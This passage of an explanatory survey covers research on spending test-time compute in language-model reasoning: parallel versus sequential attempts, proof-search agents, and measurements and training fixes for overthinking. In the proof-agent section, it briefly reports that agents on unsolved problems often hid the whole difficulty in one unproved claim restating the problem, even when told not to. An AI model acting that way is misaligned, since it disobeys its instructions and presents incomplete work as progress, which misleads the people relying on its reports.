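Some errors can't be seen from inside the chain at all. Suppose the first step picks an approach, only 40% of the model's picks can work, and nothing later reveals a bad one. This could happen if the model misreads the question and then solves the wrong problem without a slip. Checking the later steps doesn't help, but a fresh attempt may read the question correctly. With at most 30 steps for each strategy, the chances of success are:

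| First step | Each later step | Three separate attempts | One chain, three tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, errors visible | 80% | 29% | 92% |
| 40%, errors hidden | 100% | 78% | 40% |
| 40%, errors hidden | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 40%, errors hidden | 80% | 15% | 37% |

So when an error at the start is hidden, separate attempts are better only if the model is also good at finishing a workable approach once it has picked one. In the last row, most of the attempts that start well go wrong later.

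The figures for separate attempts also assume that something picks out the right answer whenever one of the three is right.

### Problems that need a long chain

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes problems on which short chains of thought are almost useless, however many a model writes. In one, a graph consists of two separate lines of points with shuffled labels. Given one endpoint, the model must work out which of two other endpoints is on the same line. The researchers treat a chain of thought as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals one point's neighbours.

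If each line has 20 links, 19 look-ups are always enough to find the answer. A chain with nine or fewer look-ups is right exactly half the time. Taking a vote among a thousand such chains is no better than guessing, because none of them contains any evidence about the answer.

In a harder version, the route passes through a series of junctions, and at each one the model can take a short path or one twice as long. A chain just long enough for the shortest route must guess the short path at every junction, which happens about once in 1,000 tries with ten junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions, even if each chain can make almost 50% more look-ups than the shortest route takes. A single chain slightly more than twice as long as the shortest route nearly always succeeds.

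They tested the harder version on small models trained for the task and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In both cases, within a certain range of lengths, making each chain slightly shorter meant that many more chains were needed to make up for it.

The proofs depend on the look-up picture, which the researchers defend only as a useful simplification. They also cover only chains too short to trace the route. Once a chain is long enough to do that, more length adds nothing, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one very long chain to several that are long enough.

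### Experiments at equal token budgets

Researchers who gave both strategies the same number of tokens have reached opposite conclusions. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) had five open-weight models make three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. In parallel runs, the model made its attempts independently and a vote decided the answer. In sequential runs, it could read and improve on its earlier attempts. Sequential runs scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% sequentially and 30.0% in parallel.

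The token limit probably explains much of this large gap. A sequential attempt can continue a solution that the previous one left unfinished, while a parallel attempt that runs out of tokens is wasted. Qwen3-235B's parallel score on AIME 2024 was 43.3% with three attempts and 40.0% with nine, as we would expect if the model ran out of tokens on the same problems each time. Some of the paper's figures also disagree. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 with six sequential attempts, the main comparison gives 60.0%, but none of the seven voting methods in a second table scores above 50.0%.

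*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite result for three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With 16,000 tokens in total, parallel chains gave about 22% higher accuracy than a single chain extended by adding the word "Wait". *ParaThinker* (2025) similarly reports that a single chain stops improving as its token limit rises, while a vote among several chains with the same total number of tokens reaches higher accuracy. Its largest vote combined 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens each.

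These experiments put different methods at a disadvantage. A tight limit on each attempt hurts the parallel method, while a forced "Wait" hurts the sequential method because it makes the model continue without any evidence of an error.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, ran a better comparison. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, to write programs, judge them and revise them. They then tested it on 456 hard problems from programming competitions, using this procedure:

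1. The model writes a program.
2. The same model judges the program eight separate times.
3. If all eight judgements are positive, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it picks one negative judgement at random and revises the program in response, for up to 16 rounds in total.

The sequential method followed one such thread for more and more rounds. The parallel method wrote up to 16 programs without revising any, and submitted the one with the most positive judgements. The approximate results were:

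| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel | 160,000 | 45% |
| Sequential | 160,000 | 49% |
| Sequential, more rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Sequential revision was ahead at every budget but levelled off at about 55%. Adding threads then added another six points but used about 15 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to different threads exploring different strategies, though further tries at the same strategy could have a similar effect.

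This matches the opening calculation fairly well. The model can use a negative judgement to find what to fix and keep the parts of the program that work. When the judgements no longer reveal errors that the model can repair, starting over is more useful than revising again.

One long chain takes more computation than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a standard model, every new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the computation for a chain grows roughly with the square of its length. One training update with answers of about 100,000 tokens took Zhang and colleagues around four hours on 256 processors, so they divided the work into rounds instead of training the model to write ever longer chains. Separate chains can also run in parallel, so they return an answer sooner.

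### Choosing among the answers

Sampling many chains gives a set of answers, but the user usually needs one. Choosing the most common answer by vote works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other answers otherwise. Among 100 samples, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the right answer gets more votes than the popular wrong one only about 13% of the time, and taking more samples lowers that chance further.

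Sharma and Chopra weighted each chain's vote by 1/*H*, where *H* is the chain's average token entropy, instead of counting all votes equally. A chain with an entropy of 0.5 therefore counts twice as much as one with an entropy of 1. In six tests with parallel chains, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points over a plain vote, but each gain on AIME was a single problem out of 30. The weighting would also strengthen a popular wrong answer when the model is most confident in that answer.

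Voting barely works for computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the model's own judgements to choose a program. When the model wrote eight programs per problem, at least one was correct on about 54% of problems. With eight judgements per program, the method chose a correct one on about 48% of problems, and with a single judgement, on about 43%. They conclude that the quality of the judgements limits the parallel method more than the number of judgements does.

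Training the model with rewards for judging programs correctly raised the share of approved programs that were correct from about 78% to 89%. When later training to write programs started from that model, the programs also improved.

Sequential revision also depends on the model's judgement, because a mistaken objection can lead the model to break a correct program. Zhang and colleagues therefore submitted the program from the earlier round when two had equal support.

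### Breadth and depth as separate shortcomings

Training often leaves a model with fewer ways to approach a problem, so the best division of effort may differ between a base model and a trained one. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, make this argument by splitting a model's uncertainty about a problem into parts. One part is uncertainty about which approaches can work at all, which depends only on the problem. The other two compare the model with an ideal one:

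breadth = Σ π\*ᵢ log(π\*ᵢ / πᵢ)

depth = Σ π\*ᵢ KL(θ\*ᵢ ‖ θᵢ)

Here πᵢ is how often the model picks approach *i*, θᵢ is how often it succeeds after picking *i*, and the asterisks mark the ideal model's values. The second sum covers only approaches that can work. KL measures the gap between two success rates, and equals −log θᵢ if the ideal model always succeeds.

Suppose an ideal model for the make-24 puzzle would open with 4×7 and 4×9 equally often and always finish. A model that opens with 4×7 90% of the time and 4×9 10% of the time, and finishes half its attempts, has a breadth term of 0.51 and a depth term of 0.69. More varied openings would lower the breadth term, and better arithmetic would lower the depth term. This split is close to Zhou and Li's distinction between access and execution.

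Choraria and colleagues then ask when it pays to explore first and concentrate on one approach afterwards. Suppose a share α of the samples goes to exploration and the rest to the best approach found. If something reliably identifies that approach, this beats ordinary sampling when

α ≤ 1 − 1/*R*, with *R* = log(1 − θ_best) / log(1 − θ_average)

Suppose one approach succeeds 10% of the time, all others fail, and the model picks the good one in 20% of its samples. Its average success rate is then 2%, *R* is 5.2, and up to 81% of the budget can go to exploration. With a budget of 16 samples, the first 11 have a 91% chance of including the good approach at least once. If the other five all use it, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 28% for 16 ordinary samples. If the model picks the good approach in only 10% of its samples, it needs 22 samples for a 90% chance of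 trying it at least once, which is more than the budget allows.

The condition about identifying the best approach is hard to meet. In this example, most of the first 11 samples fail whichever approach they use, so their results provide little evidence about which approach should get the other five.

A second result concerns when a model should switch openings after a failure. Suppose the model opens with either 4×7, which it completes half the time, or 9+7, which never works, and it has one attempt left after failing. According to the formula, switching is better if the model opens with 4×7 less than two-thirds of the time. Switching can therefore help even a model that usually picks the better opening, because a failure makes it more likely that it picked the worse one. Choraria and colleagues did not test this part of the theory, because real switches are hard to identify.

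### Refining a few paths in base and trained models

One study tested concentrating on a few paths, using 1,024 of the hardest problems from DeepMath, a collection of math problems. As a baseline, each model wrote 16 separate answers to each problem. In the two refining methods, the model instead wrote 32 short openings, a program kept the six that seemed most different from one another, and the rest of the budget went to those six. When an answer was wrong, one method branched from it at high-entropy tokens, where the model was uncertain what to write next. The other had the model write a short critique and try again.

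The share of problems solved at least once was:

| Model | 16 separate answers | Branch at high-entropy tokens | Critique and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B, instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, RLVR | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B, RLVR | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
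| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B, instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

Refining helped all five trained models, though Qwen-3 4B instruct barely improved. It greatly hurt the Qwen and Nemotron base models. The OLMo base model gained 5.7 points from branching and 3.2 from critiques, an exception to the paper's conclusion that refining does not help base models.

Differences in how varied the models' answers are could explain the pattern. Choraria and colleagues compared up to 32 answers per question and estimated how many distinct kinds each model produced. Base models had the most varied answers in all three families. But much of that variety came from wrong answers, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean more ways to reach a correct answer.

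Part of the benefit of refining may also have come from giving models that hit the token limit a second chance to finish. Trained models write longer chains, and the researchers attribute both the Nemotron instruct model's low starting score and its large gain to its often running out of tokens. The same may be true to some extent of the RLVR models, since it would otherwise be odd for Qwen-3 4B to solve 90.0% of the problems as a base model and only 68.9% after RLVR.

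Both refining methods also required information about which answers were wrong. That information is available during RLVR, but usually not when someone asks a new question. In a small training experiment with Qwen-3 1.7B, branching lowered the base model's best accuracy from 27% to 16%. A version that had already been trained further reached 61% without branching and 59% with it.

### When written steps help and when they hurt

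Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested whether writing out the steps helps at all. They built PITA, a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic. Each comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The model has to decide whether each statement is true or false.

They use "breadth" for the number of different statements of a given size, and "depth" for the number of steps in a proof, including steps into dead ends. Breadth here is variety among problems, and has nothing to do with how many alternatives a model considers at one point. The four sets of statements differ in both:

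| Set | What it contains | Shape | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any statement in propositional logic | Broad, fairly shallow | Models trained with proofs |
| Imply | Statements that use only "if … then" | Broad, fairly shallow | Models trained with proofs |
| Or | Whether a proposition appears in a list joined by "or" | Very narrow | Models trained without proofs |
| PHP | Whether pigeons can each have their own hole when each can use only certain holes | Narrow, very deep | Models trained without proofs |

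Tong and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families either to write the proof and then the verdict or to give the verdict immediately. They trained both versions only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for their set, and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

Proofs generally helped on the two broad sets, especially in larger models. But on the pigeonhole set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did up to 50 points better without proofs. This is surprising because writing out the steps seems like it should help on a problem with many steps.

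Many of the failures on deep problems came from models that did not finish their proofs and so often gave no verdict. Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

To study the pattern in a simpler setting, the researchers trained a one-layer network to tell whether one symbol comes before another on the same branch. They varied the number of branches to represent breadth and the length of each branch to represent depth. As the number of branches grew, accuracy on longer distances fell with the square of that number without written steps but stayed the same with them. But to handle branches twice as long, the network needed twice the width without written steps and four times the width with them.

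In this simple network, a long list of steps dilutes the one piece of information that matters. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives dilution as the likely reason for the results. The paper's explanation is more cautious, because the small network does not account for unfinished proofs, which are a different kind of failure from diluted information.

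The result may not carry over to reasoning models. Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy supplied proofs, without reinforcement learning. The proofs came from a fixed depth-first search, so the models learned to reproduce its dead ends. A model rewarded for correct answers could learn to take a shorter route or stop in time. A model that answers true-or-false questions immediately also has a good chance of being right, and a narrow set of problems may contain patterns it can use instead of a proof.

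These findings are compatible with those of Mirtaheri and colleagues, who found that deep problems need long chains. Their theory assumes that the chain is long enough and follows a good procedure, whereas the models trained on PITA had to write longer proofs than any they had seen, and often failed.

### Proof agents that search in parallel

Systems for mathematical research usually run many threads at once and revise the work in each over many steps. With the proof checker Lean, these systems don't have to judge which attempt is correct, because Lean accepts only complete and valid proofs. Lean also shows where an attempt fails, and this kind of error detection made the single chain so effective in the opening calculation.

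Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It stopped working on a problem after 3,000 rounds of attempts without a proof.

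The simplest version of the system runs several subagents that share nothing. Each one uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write part of a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises. If a round ends without a proof, the subagent writes down what it has learned and starts the next round from those notes. The system explores by running several subagents and goes into depth by having each one build on its own earlier work.

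In the full version, subagents can also call AlphaProof, a specialised prover, to fill gaps, and they share a pool of partial proofs. Cheaper models compare the partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a rule related to the ones for slot machines selects which to develop next. The comparison is necessary because Lean can only check whether a proof is finished, not whether an unfinished one is promising.

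In one example, about numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 or in base 4, AlphaProof proved every part of the subagent's plan except one. The subagent judged the remaining part too large and split it into three smaller claims, which AlphaProof proved on a later call. A separate attempt would have had to rediscover the parts that already worked.

Sharing mattered less than the researchers had expected. The simplest version also solved all nine problems that the full version had solved. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simplest on two of them, but about twice as much on the others. The researchers did not run the simplest version on the 344 problems that the full version had failed to solve, so it might have solved some of those too.

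The strength of the model mattered more than either design. With smaller Gemini models, the simplest version solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof's tree search, without a language model to plan the proof, also solved none.

Many rounds of revising one approach can also produce a tidy proof of everything except the hard part. On problems that the system failed to solve, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when it was told not to.

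By November 2026, a loop of writing and checking was also very effective with an open-weight model. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free service in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash revises its proofs in response to Lean's feedback. Without task-specific training, the model proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set based on an American university competition. Checking the proofs added little time, taking 9% of the total compared with 86% for writing them.

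### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Commercial models now offer a small version of this arrangement, such as the four subagents in GPT-5.6's highest effort setting. The largest public example is the system OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the solution had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The group showed that an initially smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another 17 hours of work produced a proof that Lean could check.

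The search was broad at first. OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that require proving that the fluid stays smooth, and gave others the versions that require disproving it. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and let agents communicate only within their own group, which kept one group's early mistake from spreading to all the others.

The search then narrowed. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents to it from other problems, and gave them the new solution to work from. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way.

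The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. Each agent's share was nearly twice what Zhang and colleagues' largest configuration used on a programming problem, so each agent also did a great deal of sequential work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

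People made some of the most important choices about where to search. OpenAI's staff wrote the different versions of the problem and decided when to move the agents. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to versions with an outside force after hearing about work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were doing on a related problem. OpenAI says that it had heard only a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had less of the problem left to explore than the size of the search suggests.

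OpenAI has not described a run in which the same agents worked without sharing ideas, or one in which a much smaller group had the same number of tokens. The closest comparison is the fluid problem without viscosity, which about 100 agents were enough to solve.

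## Is long reasoning wasted effort?

Nobody has tested how many fewer tokens the Navier–Stokes agents could have used. Researchers can test this for a single chain of thought by cutting it short and making the model answer at once. They have found that reasoning models can often give the right answer long before they stop writing. One view is that everything after that point is waste, which researchers call overthinking. Another is that the extra tokens are useful for checking the answer, or for guarding against mistakes on hard problems, where a model's early answers are often wrong.

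### What a length count adds together

A model can spend tokens on opening an alternative, on carrying an approach forward, or on rechecking an answer it has already settled on. A count of tokens doesn't separate these uses. Take two chains of similar length for the make-24 puzzle with 4, 5, 7 and 9:

> 9+7 = 16, leaving 4 and 5. 16+4+5 = 25, too many. Try 4×7 = 28. 9−5 = 4. 28−4 = 24.

> 4×7 = 28, leaving 5 and 9. 9−5 = 4. 28−4 = 24. Check: 4×7 is 28, 9−5 is 4, 28−4 is 24.

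The first chain uses its extra tokens to try an alternative that fails, and the second uses them to repeat simple arithmetic. Pressure to write less could remove either. Removing the repeated arithmetic would barely reduce accuracy, but a model that stopped after its first opening would fail whenever that opening was 9+7.

Rechecking is worth more on problems where a mistake is harder to spot. It can also overlap with exploration, because a model may check an answer by solving the problem in a different way. DeepSeek-R1 did this with the seating problem, and the second method was the faulty one.

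### How much comes after the answer

Three studies from 2026 measured overthinking by forcing models to answer partway through their reasoning, but each counted the waste from a different point.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, May 2026) tested three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on mathematics and science questions. It identified the earliest step at which a model, if forced to answer, gave the same answer it would eventually give, whether or not that answer was right. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step, depending on the model.

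Not all of those tokens are repetition. Suppose a model's forced answers to the seating problem are 720, 240, 480 and 720 at four evenly spaced points. The final answer appears at the first point, so every later token counts as redundant, even though the model's answer changed to 240 and then 480 before returning to 720.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, June 2026) divides the reasoning that follows the first correct forced answer into two kinds. Verbose overthinking leaves the final answer correct and only wastes tokens, while harmful overthinking ends in a wrong answer. Most of the tests used questions about images, and about 10% of the chains on those questions were harmful. A judge model classified most of the errors in thousands of harmful chains as misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and few as calculation mistakes.

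They found the same pattern in text-only models. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Qwen3's chains averaged 125.5 steps and the model answered 55.8% of questions correctly. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would have cut the average to 28.9 steps and raised accuracy to 77.9%.

The largest study came in October. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled 16 chains for each of 963 questions from six open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 Thinking models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. They cut every chain at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model write 16 answers from each cut. The share of correct answers at each cut gives an accuracy curve for the chain. From the earliest point at which the curve reaches its maximum, they computed

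overthinking ratio = tokens after that point / all reasoning tokens

accuracy loss = accuracy at that point − accuracy at the end

If a 10,000-token chain first reaches its best accuracy of 90% at 4,000 tokens and ends at 80%, its overthinking ratio is 60% and its accuracy loss is 10 points. Across all the models and tests, the ratio averaged 64.3% and the loss 9.03 points:

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy loss (points) |
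|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 |

Reasoning roughly doubled average accuracy, from 36% to 72%, so it was not wasted as a whole. But most late steps in the chains left accuracy unchanged, and among those that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases. That is good evidence of repetition, and it doesn't depend on choosing the best place to stop.

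### Why hindsight overstates the savings

The larger claims do depend on that choice. Suppose all of a model's chains run to 10,000 tokens. Half reach the right answer after 1,000 tokens and keep it, while the other half have a wrong answer at that point and correct it only at the very end. Someone who knows the answers would stop the first half at 1,000 tokens, reducing the average length to 5,500 tokens, a saving of 45%. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of chain must either stop them all at 1,000 tokens and get half the answers wrong, or let them all run and save nothing.

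Picking the best cut in hindsight also exaggerates how much accuracy a model loses by continuing. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and its true chance of being right is 50% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers sampled per cut, the best cut will look about 73% accurate on average, by luck alone. The measured loss would then be about 23 points, although the model's true accuracy never changed.

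Guan and colleagues' own checks show this bias. When they kept only 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, the overthinking ratio was 74.7% and the accuracy loss was 11.1 points. These fell to 69.1% and 9.9 points with 8 answers, 66.2% and 9.3 points with 12, and 64.3% and 9.03 points with all 16. Both were still falling at 16, so the true values are probably lower.

Their ratio also counts all the tokens in chains that never produce a correct answer, although overthinking usually means continuing after reaching one. Such a chain has zero accuracy at every cut, so it reaches its "maximum" before the first token and its ratio is 100%. If a fifth of chains were like this, they would contribute 20 percentage points to the average.

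Caldarella and colleagues count a chain as having been right if any of the answers forced by cutting it short was right. This is much like pass@k, with each cut as an attempt, and Qwen3 had more than a hundred chances per GPQA chain to hit one of four options. They reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved questions, against 11% for multiple choice), whereas guessing would produce the opposite. That makes blind guessing an unlikely explanation, but the model could still be wavering between two plausible answers, which can happen on any kind of question.

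Guan and colleagues also calculated the fewest tokens that could match the accuracy of full reasoning if the result of stopping at each point were known in advance. With a stopping point chosen separately for each chain, this would take only 14.2% of the tokens. Some of that saving comes from chains that fail wherever they stop, which would be given no tokens. They present these figures as theoretical limits, and the three published stopping methods they adapted to the same test all fell short of them.

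### When is another check worth making?

Without hindsight, a model has to weigh the chance of repairing a wrong answer against the chance of spoiling a right one. If *p* is the chance that its current answer is right, *r* the chance that further thought repairs a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one, then

gain = (1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*

Suppose further thought repairs a wrong answer with probability *r* = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability *s* = 0.02. At 80% confidence, it repairs 6% of all answers and spoils 1.6%, for a gain of 4.4 percentage points. At 95% confidence, it repairs 1.5% and spoils 1.9%, for a loss of 0.4 points. The gain is zero when the confidence *p* equals *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is 93.75%.

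The value of further thought depends on whether the model repeats a check or tries something new, as well as on how confident it is. Repeating a check should lower *r*, because the remaining mistakes are ones that check already missed. With *r* at 0.05, the break-even point drops to about 71%, and another check at 80% confidence loses 0.6 points. Trying a different method could keep *r* higher.

The formula also requires confidence to be accurate. Min and colleagues tested two common stopping signals on complete chains. One fires when the model's confidence in its forced answer exceeds 0.95, and the other when three forced answers in a row agree. When the confidence signal first fired, the answer was wrong 44% of the time, and the model would have corrected 42% of those errors if it had continued. When the agreement signal first fired, the answer was wrong 64% of the time, and the model would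 have corrected 55% of those errors.

At these averages, continuing past the confidence signal would correct about 19% of all answers, while 56% were already right. Continuing would lower accuracy only if it made more than a third of the right answers wrong. Past the agreement signal, it would have to make nearly all of them wrong. A model may repeat a wrong answer several times because it hasn't yet reached the step that would change it.

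### Stopping a chain while it runs

Stopping a chain while it runs saves tokens, but cutting as many as hindsight suggests is possible has usually lowered accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues stopped chains on image questions once the model, when forced to answer, had given the same answer for five steps in a row. This cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring only two steps cut the average chain to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%.

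They also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this increase is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of chains that reached the right answer at some point. Cutting chains short can't increase that share, but here it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that the rule stopped some chains before they recovered from a mistake.

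Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, looks for repetition before it considers the answer:

1. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before it and flags steps that add nothing new.
2. At a flagged step, the program forces an answer and measures the model's confidence in it.
3. The program waits for the next flagged step and forces another answer.
4. It stops the chain if the answers agree, the first had a confidence above 0.98, and confidence hasn't dropped noticeably since.
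5. Late in a chain, a run of repetitive steps is enough to stop it if the best answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

Across five models and five tests, PUMA reduced token use by 26.2%. Min and colleagues say that it preserved accuracy, which is true on average. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points on MATH500 and OlympiadBench for all three models whose full results appear in the main comparison, but gains on other tests made up for this. The 7B DeepSeek model gained most on AIME 2024, where its accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of three problems.

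Without the repetition detector, the program considered stopping at every step, which raised the 7B model's token savings from 35.6% to 46.0% but lowered its average accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%. Some of the extra tokens it cut were evidently useful, although a single AIME problem changes this average by 0.7 points. The rule for long runs of repetition was less risky. Between 53% and 68% of the chains it stopped, depending on the model, gave a wrong answer and would also have been wrong if they had continued.

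Asking a model to be brief is simpler, but it can remove reasoning that hard problems need. When Min and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking a word limit in the prompt, token use fell by 55.5%. Accuracy fell modestly on MATH500, from 94.4% to 89.2%, but sharply on AIME 2024, from 83.3% to 36.7%, and on AIME 2025, from 83.3% to 20.0%. This strongly supports the view of long reasoning as insurance. A user who tried the prompt only on easier problems would conclude that most of the tokens were unnecessary.

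### Do models know when to stop?

A model's probabilities might indicate that its reasoning is finished even when its usual way of choosing tokens would continue. Huang, Xia and colleagues reported evidence for this in February 2026 in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*. They searched for chains of reasoning that have a high probability as a whole under the model. At each token, the search extends four partial chains in several likely ways and keeps the four with the highest average log-probability per token. Because it uses an average instead of a total, it doesn't automatically favour short chains. When the marker that ends the reasoning appears among the likely next tokens, the search can accept the chain as finished.

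They tested this on the 7B DeepSeek model with 100 problems from MATH500:

| How the chain was chosen | Accuracy | Average tokens in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Highest probability over the whole chain | 92% | 2,609 |
| Highest probability of the latest token only | 79% | 2,129 |

When candidates were ranked by the probability of the whole chain, the end marker usually ranked first as soon as it appeared among them. When they were ranked by the probability of the latest token alone, the marker often appeared while continuing still ranked higher, and accepting it anyway produced short chains and more errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit ability to stop at the right point, which ordinary sampling hides.

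The experiment shows that a model's probabilities contain information about which chains are short and correct. But the search compares several chains, which is easier than recognising, partway through one chain, that its answer is right. Some chains reach the answer sooner than others. Guan and colleagues compared pairs of chains that the same model wrote for the same question, and found that the overthinking ratios within a pair differed by 20 points on average.

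The search also takes more compute than the table suggests, because the model has to process four chains to produce one. With it, the model solves only eight more problems out of 100 than with random sampling. This result is compatible with Min and colleagues' finding that confident answers are often wrong, because confidence in a forced answer is a different measure from the probability of a whole chain.

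Huang and colleagues then used a version of the search to generate some of the attempts in reinforcement learning, and reported that the trained models became more accurate and more concise. The trained models keep this benefit without running a search for each question. But the training also reinforces chains the model already found likely, so it may reduce variety in ways that can't be detected by measuring accuracy.

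### Why training rewards the extra checking

Reinforcement learning can cause overthinking, because it usually gives every token in a successful chain the same credit. If a model needs 600 tokens to reach the answer and uses 400 more to recheck it, the update makes all 1,000 more likely.

Wei, Shi and colleagues looked for this effect while training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO (*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, 2026). As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the correct answer first appeared. Among attempts at the same question, successful ones also repeated their final answer more often than failed ones. Wei and colleagues see this as the start of a feedback loop in which success and needless checking become linked. The same pattern could arise if checking sometimes helped an attempt succeed, so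 it doesn't prove the repetition was useless.

Wei and colleagues' remedy is to edit successful chains during training. A program finds an early point from which the model can state the correct answer and end its reasoning, then deletes the rest. The edited chain scores 1, an unedited chain with a right answer scores 0, and a chain with a wrong answer scores −1. The update doesn't penalise the part that the original and edited chains share, so training doesn't discourage the reasoning that led to the answer. They report that reasoning became shorter without losing performance in mathematics, science and programming, and that most of the reduction came after the answer had appeared.

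Training can legitimately use hindsight because the training program has the correct answers. But the finished model doesn't have them, and it may have learned to stop at its first plausible answer, whether or not it is right.

A plain length penalty carries more of this risk. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, tested one in the form of a bonus for brevity:

bonus = 0.2 × length of the shortest correct chain / length of this correct chain

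If the shortest correct chain has 2,000 tokens, it gets a bonus of 0.2, and a correct chain of 8,000 tokens gets 0.05. The longer chain gets the same bonus whether its extra 6,000 tokens corrected a bad start or repeated earlier reasoning.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a method called DASH, which finds the points where a chain commits to an answer and gives credit to each stretch between them. A stretch that leads to a right answer gets positive credit, and one that leads to a wrong answer gets negative credit. Confirming the same right answer again earns less each time. They trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, with these results:

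| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% |

The brevity bonus hardly changed average accuracy compared with GRPO alone, but it raised accuracy on Minerva and lowered it on AIME 2024. Lee and colleagues attribute its weakness on AIME to poorer self-correction, meaning that fewer chains recovered after committing to a wrong answer. That explanation fits the AIME 2024 result, but on AIME 2025 the bonus did slightly better than GRPO alone.

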